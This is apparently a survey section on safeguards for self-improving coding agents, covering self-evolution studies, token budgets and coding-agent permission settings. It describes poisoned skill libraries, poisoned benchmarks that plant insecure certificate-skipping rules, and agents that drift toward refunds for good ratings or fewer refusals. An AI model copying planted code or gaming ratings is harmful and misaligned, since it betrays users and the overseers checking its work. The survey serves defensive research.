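Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, tested RSEA, an agent that improves itself only by rewriting text. The text consists of a short strategy, a list of skills (written rules, not programs) and a playbook of step-by-step procedures. The runtime places all three ahead of each task in the prompt, which adds at most a few hundred tokens.

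In each generation, the agent attempts some practice tasks, and the model rewrites the text based on the agent's successes and failures. The system then scores the agent on held-out tasks, which are not used in the rewriting. A rewrite becomes the new working text if the agent scores at least as high with it as with the current text. The system keeps the rewrite for final use only if its score is higher than the best so far, which starts as the agent's score with no added text. If no rewrite beats that starting score, the final agent runs without added text.

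On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based game, the saved text raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 64.6% to 69.3%. Some of the gain came from specific advice. The model had written a note to use the desk lamp before examining an object, and success on tasks of that type rose from 6.7% to 26.7%. Success on cleaning tasks fell from 80.0% to 73.5%.

A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did not clearly improve with RSEA on three other benchmarks. It solved 24 of 60 customer-service tasks with RSEA and 25 without it, and 4 of 30 web research questions with RSEA and 5 without it. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, every rewrite lowered the held-out score, so the system rejected them all.

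Another method in the comparison, Dynamic Cheatsheet, updates its notes as it works and has no held-out test. It did slightly better than RSEA on ALFWorld (70.7%), but on WebShop it scored 0.136, while the agent without notes scored 0.429. The two methods differ in other ways too, so Nguyen and colleagues also ran RSEA on ALFWorld without held-out tasks. This version chose a text that scored 100% on the practice tasks and 66.7% on new ones. With the held-out test, RSEA scored 67.3% on the new tasks. The test made little difference to the final result there, but without it the developers would have had a score that was far too high.

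Nguyen and colleagues call RSEA "monotone-safe" because it never did significantly worse than the plain agent. With so few tasks, a real loss could easily have gone unnoticed. If the two sets of customer-service results are independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 19 percentage points to a gain of 16.

### Useful experience and weaker refusals

RSEA measured success at tasks, but notes can also change which requests an agent refuses. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B that summarised strategies from three rounds of ordinary bug repair. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the bug repair, and 54.4% with its own strategies in the prompt. The share of requests that produced working harmful code, by the benchmark's measure, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

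The same researchers gave seven models records of earlier dealings with customers or patients, including the feedback on each. In 40 test cases, their responses went against the interests of the user or the business 71.8% of the time on average, and never did so without the records. The researchers wrote the records themselves to test for bad shortcuts, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the problem arises in normal use. A simulation of 100 customer-service rounds shows how it can arise. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its unsafe responses rose sharply.

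Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether harmless experience alone can cause such changes. They let seven models build up notes from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. Every model carried out more of these requests than before. For five of the models, the researchers also replaced the notes with extra system instructions of the same length, to check whether a longer prompt had the same effect.

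| Harmful web requests carried out (%) | No notes | With notes | Other text of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the notes clearly mattered more than their length. Zhao and colleagues explain that the notes describe how to complete tasks but not when to stop, which makes the agent more inclined to act. But some of the change came from greater competence. In 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe responses on a separate set of household tasks, depending on the model, the agent had previously failed because of formatting errors rather than refused, and the notes fixed those errors.

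Notes about past refusals reduced the unsafe behaviour, but they also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

### Saved tools and copied skills

An agent that saves code for reuse can repeat the code's flaws in later tasks. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and might lead the agent to build a tool, and the second was similar but involved a security risk. On average, the agent handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. This total includes 34.5% where the saved tool had a flaw and 31.0% where the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. Even a perfect static analysis of the saved tools would not have caught the failures where the tool was sound.

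The agents also often accepted malicious code from other people's projects. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time. When the researchers told it to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69.0% of the time.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EVOMAL*, examined a more active threat, using a coding agent that kept a library of programs called skills. For each task, the agent searched the library, read the five closest matches as examples and wrote a new skill. The researchers added eight malicious skills to 232 harmless ones and wrapped the harmful code in ordinary-looking boilerplate that models tend to copy. For the attack to work, the agent only had to read a planted skill and reproduce the harmful part in a skill of its own, without ever running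 the planted one.

Across six models and 153 software tasks, the agents did this on 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks. These rates were 18 to 32 percentage points higher than in a control that used the same skills without the harmful code and its wrapping. Nearly all the copies ran and contacted the attacker's simulated server. The researchers asked the agent to write a reusable tool for every task and chose tasks where such tools were relevant, which probably raised the rates. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate was 41.8% on the chosen tasks but 25.8% on all 500 tasks in the benchmark.

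Deleting the planted skills did not always end the problem. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the agent was still writing malicious skills on 68% of tasks five rounds after the deletion, because it was now copying its own copies. Wu and colleagues describe this spread with a formula from the study of epidemics:

*ρ* = *c* · *q* · *φ*.

Here *q* is how often a malicious skill appears in the agent's search results per round, *c* is the chance that the agent copies a malicious skill that appears there, and *φ* is the share of new skills that remain in the library for the next round. The product *ρ* is the average number of new malicious skills that each existing one produces. The infection tends to die out if *ρ* is below 1 and can keep growing if it is above 1.

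Three of the six models remained infected after the deletion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest copying rate, but its infection collapsed because its copies were so specific to one task that later searches didn't find them. The formula had wrongly predicted that this infection would persist. Wu and colleagues suggest that the copies crowded one another out of the search results, an effect the formula doesn't account for.

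### Poisoned benchmarks

Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, gave the attacker even less access. The attacker could only supply the benchmark that the agent used to improve itself, and had no access to the agent or its saved text. The title refers to a 1984 lecture in which Ken Thompson showed that a compromised compiler could reinsert its hidden flaw even when someone rebuilt it from clean source code.

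The main benchmark asked agents to write programs that fetch web pages. Such programs should normally check a server's certificate, which proves its identity. The poisoned tasks used test servers whose certificates would fail this check, so an agent could pass only by turning the check off. Roesner and Kohno then had the evolved agents solve, three times each, ten ordinary tasks where the check would have worked.

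The experiments tested the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent and Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine in which one agent edits another's instructions. Each number below shows how many of one evolved agent's 30 programs were insecure.

| Agent and model | After the poisoned benchmark | After a clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
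| Darwin Gödel Machine, gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | None reported |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | None reported |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

The results for the Darwin Gödel Machine come from a modified version. The original prompt told the agent to make general improvements and discouraged changes tailored to the benchmark, and in early trials the agent produced no tools of the kind the attack needed. Roesner and Kohno changed the prompt to encourage such tools, but left the other two agents' prompts unchanged. A second planted flaw, which turned off the check on digitally signed data, worked at least partly on all three agents, but several others failed in early trials.

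The Darwin Gödel Machine wrote the flaw into a tool that produced insecure code for the agent to paste in. The other two saved it as a written instruction. Some instructions were conditional, such as turning the check off "when needed", but the models applied them everywhere.

After further training of the scaffold on a clean benchmark, the three agents still wrote 28, 30 and 30 insecure programs out of 30. A benchmark that tested security in general did no better (27, 30 and 30). Only a benchmark designed to counter this particular flaw helped. It cut the counts to 8, 0 and 0, but only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction entirely. A maintainer who doesn't know what the flaw is would struggle to write such a benchmark.

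### Which of these harms need code to run

| Measured harm | What triggers it | Effect of the no-execution rule in the agent's own session |
|---|---|---|
| Copied skills contact an attacker's server | A run executes the skill | Prevents it |
| A saved tool has a security flaw | A later run executes the tool | Prevents it |
| The agent refuses fewer harmful requests | A later run reads the notes | None |
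| The agent grants refunds to earn good ratings | A later run reads the records | None |
| The agent writes programs that skip the certificate check | A later run reads the instruction | None |

The separation is less clean in practice. In *EVOMAL*, the agent can copy a malicious skill after only reading it, so an agent under the no-execution rule could still save harmful code to be run later. The insecure web programs also do damage only once somebody uses them.

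The experiments with poisoned benchmarks did require running code, because the agents learned from test results. The agent in the running example can't run tests, but it would face the same risk if the maintainers tested its proposals and reported the results to the next run, as suggested above. A faulty or malicious test could then lead it to save a bad rule without breaking any limit.

### Write limits on text that later runs read

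The write limit in the running example restricts only where the agent saves its notes. These further limits would restrict which text reaches a later run, and in what form.

| Limit | In the running example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit | The next run reads at most three short notes | Measured indirectly |
| Fixed formats | A note has set fields and may contain no code | Proposed, with no direct test |
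| Review before reuse | The next run reads only notes that a maintainer has approved | Measured with LLM reviewers; a human gate rests on a proof |
| Held-out tests | The runtime tries each note on separate tasks first | Measured for performance, not for safety |
| Provenance records | The runtime records where each note came from | Measured in a simplified test |
| Rollback | The maintainers restore an earlier set of notes | Proposed |

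Limiting how much saved text a run reads works better than limiting how much the folder holds. In the tests of harmless experience, agents behaved less safely as they read more notes at once. In *EVOMAL*, showing DeepSeek-V4-Pro three skills instead of five lowered the copying rate from 41.8% to 30.7%. But cutting the library's harmless skills from 232 to 64 raised the rate to 60.1%, because the malicious skills then had less competition in searches. A one-line harmful instruction would fit within any practical size limit, just as it would fit within the token cap.

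A ban on code in notes would have kept the copied programs out of the library, but not the written instructions in the poisoned-benchmark experiments. The ban might not make the notes much less useful. When Nguyen and colleagues gave the ALFWorld agent only one of RSEA's three kinds of text, it still solved 67% to 70% of tasks, compared with 64% when it had no text. Separate fields for the file, the observation and the evidence might also help a reviewer spot an order such as "ignore the type-checker", though none of these studies tested that.

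Review by another model had mixed results. The Self-Improving Coding Agent already submits each change to three LLM reviewers, and they approved the insecure instructions. In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent labelled the change a "security anti-pattern" and proposed softening it, but the reviewers requested only simpler wording and the instruction remained. Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer instructed to veto security problems. It approved the first change on the grounds that the insecure setting was only for test environments, and the agent then solved half the ordinary tasks insecurely. In the next generation, the reviewer objected, and all the solutions were safe. This test of the added reviewer was a single experiment with Qwen3.5-397B.

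Static analysis can also misclassify the skills that agents write. In *EVOMAL*, a standard code scanner flagged 85% of the agents' malicious skills and 19% of their harmless ones. After a small change to the attack, it flagged only 7% of the malicious skills.

Wu and colleagues propose a stricter gate that keeps new skills out of the agent's search results until a trusted curator signs them. This reduces *q* in their formula to practically zero for unsigned skills. They prove that the gate stops the spread, provided that the agent can't forge signatures and the curator doesn't sign a malicious skill. An approved malicious skill could still infect a single task. The gate also prevents the agent from benefiting from its own work until the curator has reviewed it. The running example already has such a gate for code, and the maintainers could add one for notes by having later runs read notes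 only from a second folder that the agent can't write to.

Researchers have better measurements for instructions that tell the agent how to treat saved text, although nothing enforces these instructions. Wu and colleagues added four lines to the system prompt telling the agent to distrust the suspicious boilerplate and not reproduce it. The copying rate fell to 6.7% or less in every test, with no significant loss in completed tasks. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat memories as references, not rules, which raised its refusal rate only from 54.4% to 66.9%. Wu's instructions target one known pattern, which may explain why they worked much better.

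Held-out tests have the strongest direct evidence, but harmful notes can pass them in two ways. First, a note can pass by chance. If a note lowers an agent's success rate from 50% to 40%, the agent would still score higher with the note than without it about 21% of the time on 20 held-out tasks, and about 2% of the time on 200. Second, the tests may not measure the harm. A program that skips the certificate check works normally on ordinary tasks, and an agent that refuses fewer harmful requests may be just as good at repairing bugs. If the held-out tasks come from the poisoned benchmark itself, following the bad instruction will even raise the agent's score.

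The trials suggested earlier compare the running example's token use with and without a new note. Its maintainers could extend them by counting how many known faults the agent finds in a private set of files. They would also need to test the agent on requests it should refuse and files with planted instructions it should ignore. Such trials take many model calls. RSEA's search on the customer-service tasks used 190 calls for rewriting and selection, almost four times the running example's limit for a whole run.

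When a model summarises a web page or a borrowed source file in a note, the note looks like the agent's own work. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that the platform keep a record of each memory's source, level of trust and history of changes, and check that record before the agent uses a tool. A summary of untrusted text would then have no more authority than the original.

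*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) also records which earlier entries influenced each new one, with signatures to detect tampering. In a deterministic test of the mechanism, it was the only one of three configurations that blocked every memory-poisoning attack in three sets. The guarantee holds only while the system correctly identifies strong influences, which is harder when a model has reworded the text. Provenance also offers little protection against notes from harmless tasks, because every source in their history is legitimate.

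Rollback depends on these records. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes designs that attach a source, a version and a time to each memory so that maintainers can audit it and restore an earlier state. The *EVOMAL* results show why deleting the original bad note may not be enough, since its copies can have new names and contents. Unless a record of influences lets maintainers find and delete those copies too, they would have to restore the whole folder to a date before the first bad note and lose every useful note since.

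## Experiments on token budgets and what agents can do

Everything an agent does uses tokens, including trials of saved notes, so a tight token budget limits both useful and harmful work. It lowers risk without severely limiting the agent's usefulness only if the harmful work needs more tokens than the useful work. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of when that is true.

### A simulated network attack

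The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 attack steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody defends the network and setting off an alarm carries no penalty, so it is an easier target than a well-protected real one.

The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* with a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

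| Model | Average steps reached, of 32 | Runs that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |

The strongest American models in the joint assessment averaged 28.5 steps.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, and that the first version of Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million. The budget matters less for a model that gets stuck before its tokens run out. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 on slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, but then stalled.

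AISI's totals include input, output and reasoning tokens. If they also count text again each time the runtime resends it, the comparable total for the running example is about 7.8 million tokens for a full run, or 1.2 million with input capped at 20,000 tokens per call. None of these models could have finished the attack with either budget. The agent in the running example could not start the attack with any budget, because it has no shell or network tool.

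### Long tasks and short harms

A total token budget roughly limits how long a task an agent can complete. For 289 software and security tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take. As a rule of thumb, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions, although individual tasks vary widely. On security tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that the best models could complete with 80% reliability from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

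Small cuts to the token budget, however, prevent few successes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. On those figures, a doubling adds about 5 points, so halving the budget from 50 million would remove less than a fifth of the successes. A budget meant to prevent a long attack has to be many times smaller than the attack requires.

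Some useful work gains little from a larger token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much larger budgets helped on seven benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software problems, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens raised scores by 0.3 points. Scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, barely rose beyond 16,000 tokens. The gain was larger on FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, where going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised the share of problems solved by an average of 11.7 percentage points, though the test used only 12 problems.

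Bug repair can take far fewer tokens than the simulated attack. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, Claude Code used about 63,000 tokens per bug when it could not run tests. If the two studies count tokens in the same way, the attack needed nearly 500 times as many. A developer could allow ten times the usual amount for a repair and still stay far below the attack's 30 million tokens.

This is the strongest argument for treating a token budget as a safety measure, but it applies only to long operations, not to harms that take a few dozen tokens. The other limits in the running example already rule out the attack, so the budget helps most if one of them fails.

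To choose a token budget, a developer could use a measure that AISI attributes to Irregular, a security company: the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure falls as a larger budget lets more attempts succeed, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. If the developer measures it on the agent's own useful tasks, the lowest point shows where further increases start to bring little benefit.

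### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also held the total budget fixed and divided it among separate attempts. The percentages below are averages over six models at the largest budget tested. A task counts as solved if any attempt solves it. On HealthBench, an attempt solves a task if it scores above a threshold set at the median.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One attempt | Ten attempts | Total at which ten attempts begin to do better |
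|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

On the last three benchmarks, short attempts ran out of tokens before making enough progress, unless the total budget was very large. Newer models also gained less from dividing the budget.

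Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is a suitable measure for attacks, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and can usually tell when that happens. If Kimi K3's true chance of completing the simulated attack is one in ten, ten independent runs have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. An agent that proposes ten repairs under the no-execution rule has no comparable way to identify one that works. When McFadyen and colleagues gave no feedback and counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. A budget that resets with each run may therefore restrict useful work more than an attack that someone can keep retrying.

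These results don't isolate the effect of a per-call cap. Every attempt contained many calls, each call allowed 16,000 tokens of reasoning, and no notes carried over between attempts. A direct test would fix the total output tokens and vary only the per-call cap, for example by comparing 50 calls of 4,000 output tokens with 200 calls of 1,000.

The comparison is hard to make fair because the runtime resends the conversation with every call, so the shorter calls would raise input in the running example from 7.6 million tokens to about 61 million. The researchers would need a second version in which both arrangements also read the same total number of tokens. They should test ordinary repairs and simulated attacks, each with and without notes saved between calls, because notes let short calls build on one another. If the lower cap reduced success at attacks much more than success at repairs,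 that would be evidence that it lowers risk and not just ability.

### Accuracy when answers have to be short

More is known about limits on a single answer. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4-reasoning, a model trained to reason at length, answered 72.2% of problems correctly and used about 6,000 tokens on each. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it answered 53.5% correctly. Phi-4, a related model without that training, answered 78.9% correctly using an average of 379 tokens, so the same limit would rarely affect it. The reasoning models' accuracy fell sharply when the limit was below about 512 tokens.

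The drop was larger in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), which tested a small Qwen model on several sets of mathematics problems. Lowering its limit from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 cut average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%, and 93.3% of answers hit the lower limit, including nearly all of those to the competition problems. Results on MATH-500 were less affected, because many of its problems have short solutions. Two versions of the model that had learned to reason briefly scored 61.0% and 62.3% at about the same length, close to the original model's accuracy under the higher limit.

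The shape of the curve changes with the difficulty of the question. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) grouped questions by how often models solved them and compared answers of different lengths. The models chose these lengths themselves, so the comparison does not directly show what a cap would do.

| Questions | Accuracy as reasoning gets longer |
|---|---|
| Easy | High at almost every length, with a slight drop for very long answers |
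| Sometimes solved | Highest near or just below the average length of a correct answer, lower for much shorter or longer ones |
| Hardest | Low at every length |

Experiments that removed reasoning altogether also found larger drops in accuracy on harder problems. *DyCon* (2026) reports that removing reasoning hurt accuracy much more on complex problems than on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested understanding of sentences with clauses nested inside one another. On hard questions about deeply nested but plausible sentences, Claude's accuracy was 18.0% without reasoning and 58.8% with it. On easy questions about the simplest plausible sentences, its accuracy was already 99.2% without reasoning.

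A cap on reasoning therefore has the most effect on tasks near the limit of a model's ability. It would do little to prevent a harmful act that is easy for the model, such as writing a script that deletes files.

Models do not always use more tokens as problems get harder. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6's failed attempts averaged 101,700 tokens on the easiest level and 73,900 on the hardest, perhaps because it abandoned each approach sooner. Both figures are far above the running example's 4,000. Some long answers are wasted on repetition. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that, when always choosing the most likely next token, most of the reasoning models it tested got stuck repeating themselves more often on hard competition problems than on easy ones. A cap would end those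 loops without reducing accuracy.

### Replies cut off at the cap

A mathematics answer that stops too early is just wrong. For an agent that saves files, the result depends on where the cut falls.

If the model uses all 4,000 tokens on reasoning, it never reaches its tool request, and the agent uses one of its 50 calls without taking any action. If the output is cut off in the middle of a save request, no file changes. Both outcomes waste money but do little other harm.

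Saving a long file in several parts is riskier. Suppose the agent proposes a clean-up script. The first call saves a function that deletes old logs, and the next call should add a check that the script is in the right folder. If the second reply hits the cap and the run then ends, the proposals folder contains the deletion function without the check. A Python file that stops between two functions still parses. The type-checker will report an error if the saved code refers to something missing, but it won't detect a missing check that no other code refers to.

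The runtime can prevent this by keeping the parts out of the proposals folder until the agent marks the file as complete, then running the analysers on the whole file. That doesn't help when the agent responds to a cut-off by writing a shorter version. That version may leave out error handling, and no analyser would flag it as incomplete. The runtime should therefore record which proposals followed a cut-off reply, so that a reviewer knows to look for omissions.

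### Telling an agent what it has left

An agent that knows its remaining budget might plan its work to fit, and researchers have tried several ways of giving it that information. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) presents Budget Tracker, which shows the agent how many times it has used each tool and how many uses remain. The model is meant to adapt without further training, which would suit a self-improving agent whose weights stay fixed.

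*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) counts tokens instead. After each step, the runtime reports how many the agent has left and how many the last step used. Before the next step, the agent has to state how many it will use. Only the agent's own output counts, not the contents of files it opens, so an agent that tried to save tokens could increase the bill by opening large files.

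*BAGEN* (2026) counts both input and output tokens. It asks the agent whether it can finish within the limit, and the agent answers with either a range for how many more tokens it needs or "impossible". The second answer would be useful in the running example, because an agent that recognised by call 30 that it couldn't finish could stop before saving half a change.

Telling an agent its limit does not guarantee that it will spend less. In the bug-repair experiment, OpenCode ignored the quota of one test run stated in its prompt. A live countdown may work better than a quota in the prompt. A developer could test this by enforcing the same budget with and without a countdown and comparing spending, success and the number of unfinished files.

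A countdown could also make the agent hurry. The prompt in the AppWorld experiment, where the agent does tasks in simulated apps, includes the instruction to "think enough to act well but no more". Under that instruction, an agent low on tokens might reasonably skip a last type-check. The runtime could prevent this by reserving the last few calls for running the analysers and fixing what they find.

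### A fixed cap as models improve

Models can do more with the same number of tokens each year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* limited every security task to 2.5 million tokens. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time within this limit had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, if a token cap held a model to one-hour tasks, its successors a year later could complete tasks of nearly six hours under the same cap.

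Two later models exceeded that trend. Within 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, each of at least eight hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. AISI also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. A developer who sets a budget after testing a model would need to test again when the provider updates it, even if its name stays the same.

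If a more efficient model used half as many tokens for every task, the developer could halve the budget and keep the same balance between allowing useful work and preventing harm. The balance worsens if the number of tokens needed falls faster for harmful tasks than for useful ones, and there is some evidence of this. In the regressions by McFadyen and colleagues, the newest model needed about 75% fewer output tokens than the oldest to solve a security task of average difficulty, but only about 19% fewer for a software problem in SWE-Bench Pro. The two comparisons used different models, and each covers only the tasks a model could solve, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

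AISI found that newer models gain more from each extra token, but *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found no consistent trend. The choice of benchmarks may explain the difference. In an analysis by McFadyen and colleagues, newer models gained clearly more from extra tokens on security tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but not on the other three benchmarks. MIRI agrees that newer models do better on a given budget and can make use of larger budgets.

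Spending limits can loosen even faster, because token prices differ so much between models. At the prices AISI gives for a 100-million-token run, $4 buys about 4.7 million tokens of Claude Opus 4.6, 8.7 million of GLM-5.2 and 336 million of DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far in the simulated attack as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the extra tokens did not make up for the difference in ability. But a maintainer who switches to a cheaper model should still lower the spending limit or set a separate limit in tokens.

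### Checks and readable reasoning

A tight budget can also make an agent more likely to cause harm by mistake, because an agent with no tokens left to check its work leaves its first mistake in place. AISI points out that agents use tokens for planning and checking as well as for the steps of a task, and that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work. On SWE-Bench Pro, letting models revise and resubmit raised the share of problems solved by 14.4 percentage points, when a problem counted as solved if any submission was correct.

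The no-execution rule stops the agent from running its code, which is the strongest kind of check. Extra tokens probably help less without it, which weakens the case for a very large budget. The agent can still use them to reread a change, compare it with the rest of the repository and respond to a type-checker's warnings, all of which could prevent an accidental deletion.

Shorter reasoning also leaves less for a person or another model to monitor. A hard cap cuts off the end of the reasoning, where the model might have stated its conclusion or noticed a problem. Training a model to be brief shortens the reasoning throughout but barely changes accuracy. Accuracy scores don't measure whether the missing text would have revealed anything to a monitor. To test this, a researcher could plant harmful instructions in an agent's files, vary the cap, and count how often a monitor that reads the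 reasoning notices that the agent has followed them.

Until someone has measured that, a tight total budget with a fairly generous per-call cap looks safer than the reverse. The total budget stops a long operation, and the generous per-call cap lets the agent finish a file and check it.

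## Deployed coding agents: settings in use and reported failures

A developer who wants the three limits could start from a commercial coding agent and tighten its settings. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can both run commands and edit a whole project without asking. To protect the rest of the computer, Codex relies first on the operating system, while Claude Code relies on a second model that reviews the agent's actions.

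### Default settings in Codex and Claude Code

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs commands inside a sandbox that the operating system enforces. On a developer's own machine, these commands can write only to the project folder and temporary folders, and have no network access. Codex can act within these limits without approval but must ask a person before exceeding them. OpenAI recommends this arrangement for most tasks.

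Claude Code versions 2.1.283 and later start interactive sessions in auto mode. The agent reads files and edits the working directory freely, and a second model, the classifier, reviews most other actions. It blocks actions that go beyond the user's request or seem to follow hostile instructions in something the agent has read. Claude Code also has an operating-system sandbox for shell commands, but the developer has to turn it on. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the sandbox as optional extra protection for auto mode.

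| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Starting mode | Edits files and runs commands in the project | Edits files in the project; the classifier reviews most commands |
| Operating-system sandbox | On | Off until the developer turns it on |
| Network access for commands | Off | Open, subject to review |
| Read-only mode | No edits or commands without approval | No edits to source files before approval, but commands can run |
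| The agent's own settings folder | Read-only if it exists, enforced by the operating system | The classifier reviews each write |
| Limit on tokens or money | None in the sandbox and approval settings | None in the permission modes |

With either product's default settings, an agent started in its own repository could rewrite its scaffold without review, except for a few protected folders such as the one where Git stores the project's history.

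A developer could come closer to enforcing the write limit by starting Codex inside the proposals folder. The operating system would then confine writes to that folder and the temporary folders. The agent could still run commands there, so the no-execution rule would need a different setting.

### Read-only modes

According to OpenAI, Codex's read-only mode lets the agent inspect files but requires approval for it to edit them or run commands. If the developer also sets Codex never to ask for approval, the agent can only read. That combination comes closest to a ready-made no-execution rule, but it leaves the agent nowhere to save a proposal. A small program outside the agent could save the agent's final reply in the proposals folder.

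Claude Code's plan mode is less strict, because the agent may still run shell commands. In the usual configuration, the classifier decides which commands can run, and they aren't limited to a fixed list of harmless ones. If the developer started the session with the option to bypass permissions, most commands run unchecked during planning.

Claude Code's "don't ask" mode suits an unattended agent better. It refuses any action that would normally need a person's approval unless the developer has approved it in advance. Read-only shell commands still run, so a developer who wants the no-execution rule must also deny the shell tool outright. Deny rules apply in every mode.

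The ban has to cover more than one tool. Claude Code can offer a separate tool for PowerShell, the Windows command language, and a Monitor tool that passes commands to the shell. An optional feature, Code Mode, lets the agent run shell commands in forms that command-specific rules don't match. Denying whole tools is therefore safer than listing forbidden commands, and again follows the principle of fail-safe defaults.

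Defaults also change with updates. Claude Code used to start in a mode that asks before most actions. Anthropic changed the default to auto mode, first for some subscription plans and then for interactive sessions on every plan, but users who had chosen a mode in their settings kept it. The default for unattended runs became stricter in version 2.1.302. Since then, an unattended run with no chosen mode refuses any action that would need approval, whereas some earlier versions could start such runs in auto mode. A maintainer who relies on a particular limit should therefore set it explicitly.

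### A second model as reviewer

Some of the classifier's rules cover code that will run later. By default, it blocks the agent from committing a change that would send secrets out of the repository when run, for example in an automated build. It also blocks the agent from merging a change that no person has approved and from approving its own changes. In the running example, rules like these would protect the maintainers' key to the working scaffold.

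However, the classifier evaluates each case, while the save tool in the running example applies a fixed rule. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety. When Claude Code itself sends the request for review, it leaves out the contents of files and web pages, so text planted in them can't influence the classifier directly. This also means the classifier evaluates an action without access to what the agent has just read.

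A user can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block matching actions. The classifier rereads the conversation each time to find the limit, so the limit may be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message. The input cap described earlier would create the same problem for any rule that exists only in the conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must always hold.

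Codex also has an optional reviewing model, but it reviews only requests that already need approval, such as a request to leave the sandbox. Actions inside the sandbox go ahead without review. If the reviewer fails or takes too long, Codex does not carry out the action.

### Spending

The modes described so far restrict an agent's actions but not its spending. For unattended runs, Claude Code has separate options to limit the number of turns and the cost, but neither applies unless the developer sets it. Automatic review adds to the cost of using Codex, and it can add to the cost of Claude Code on company and pay-per-use accounts.

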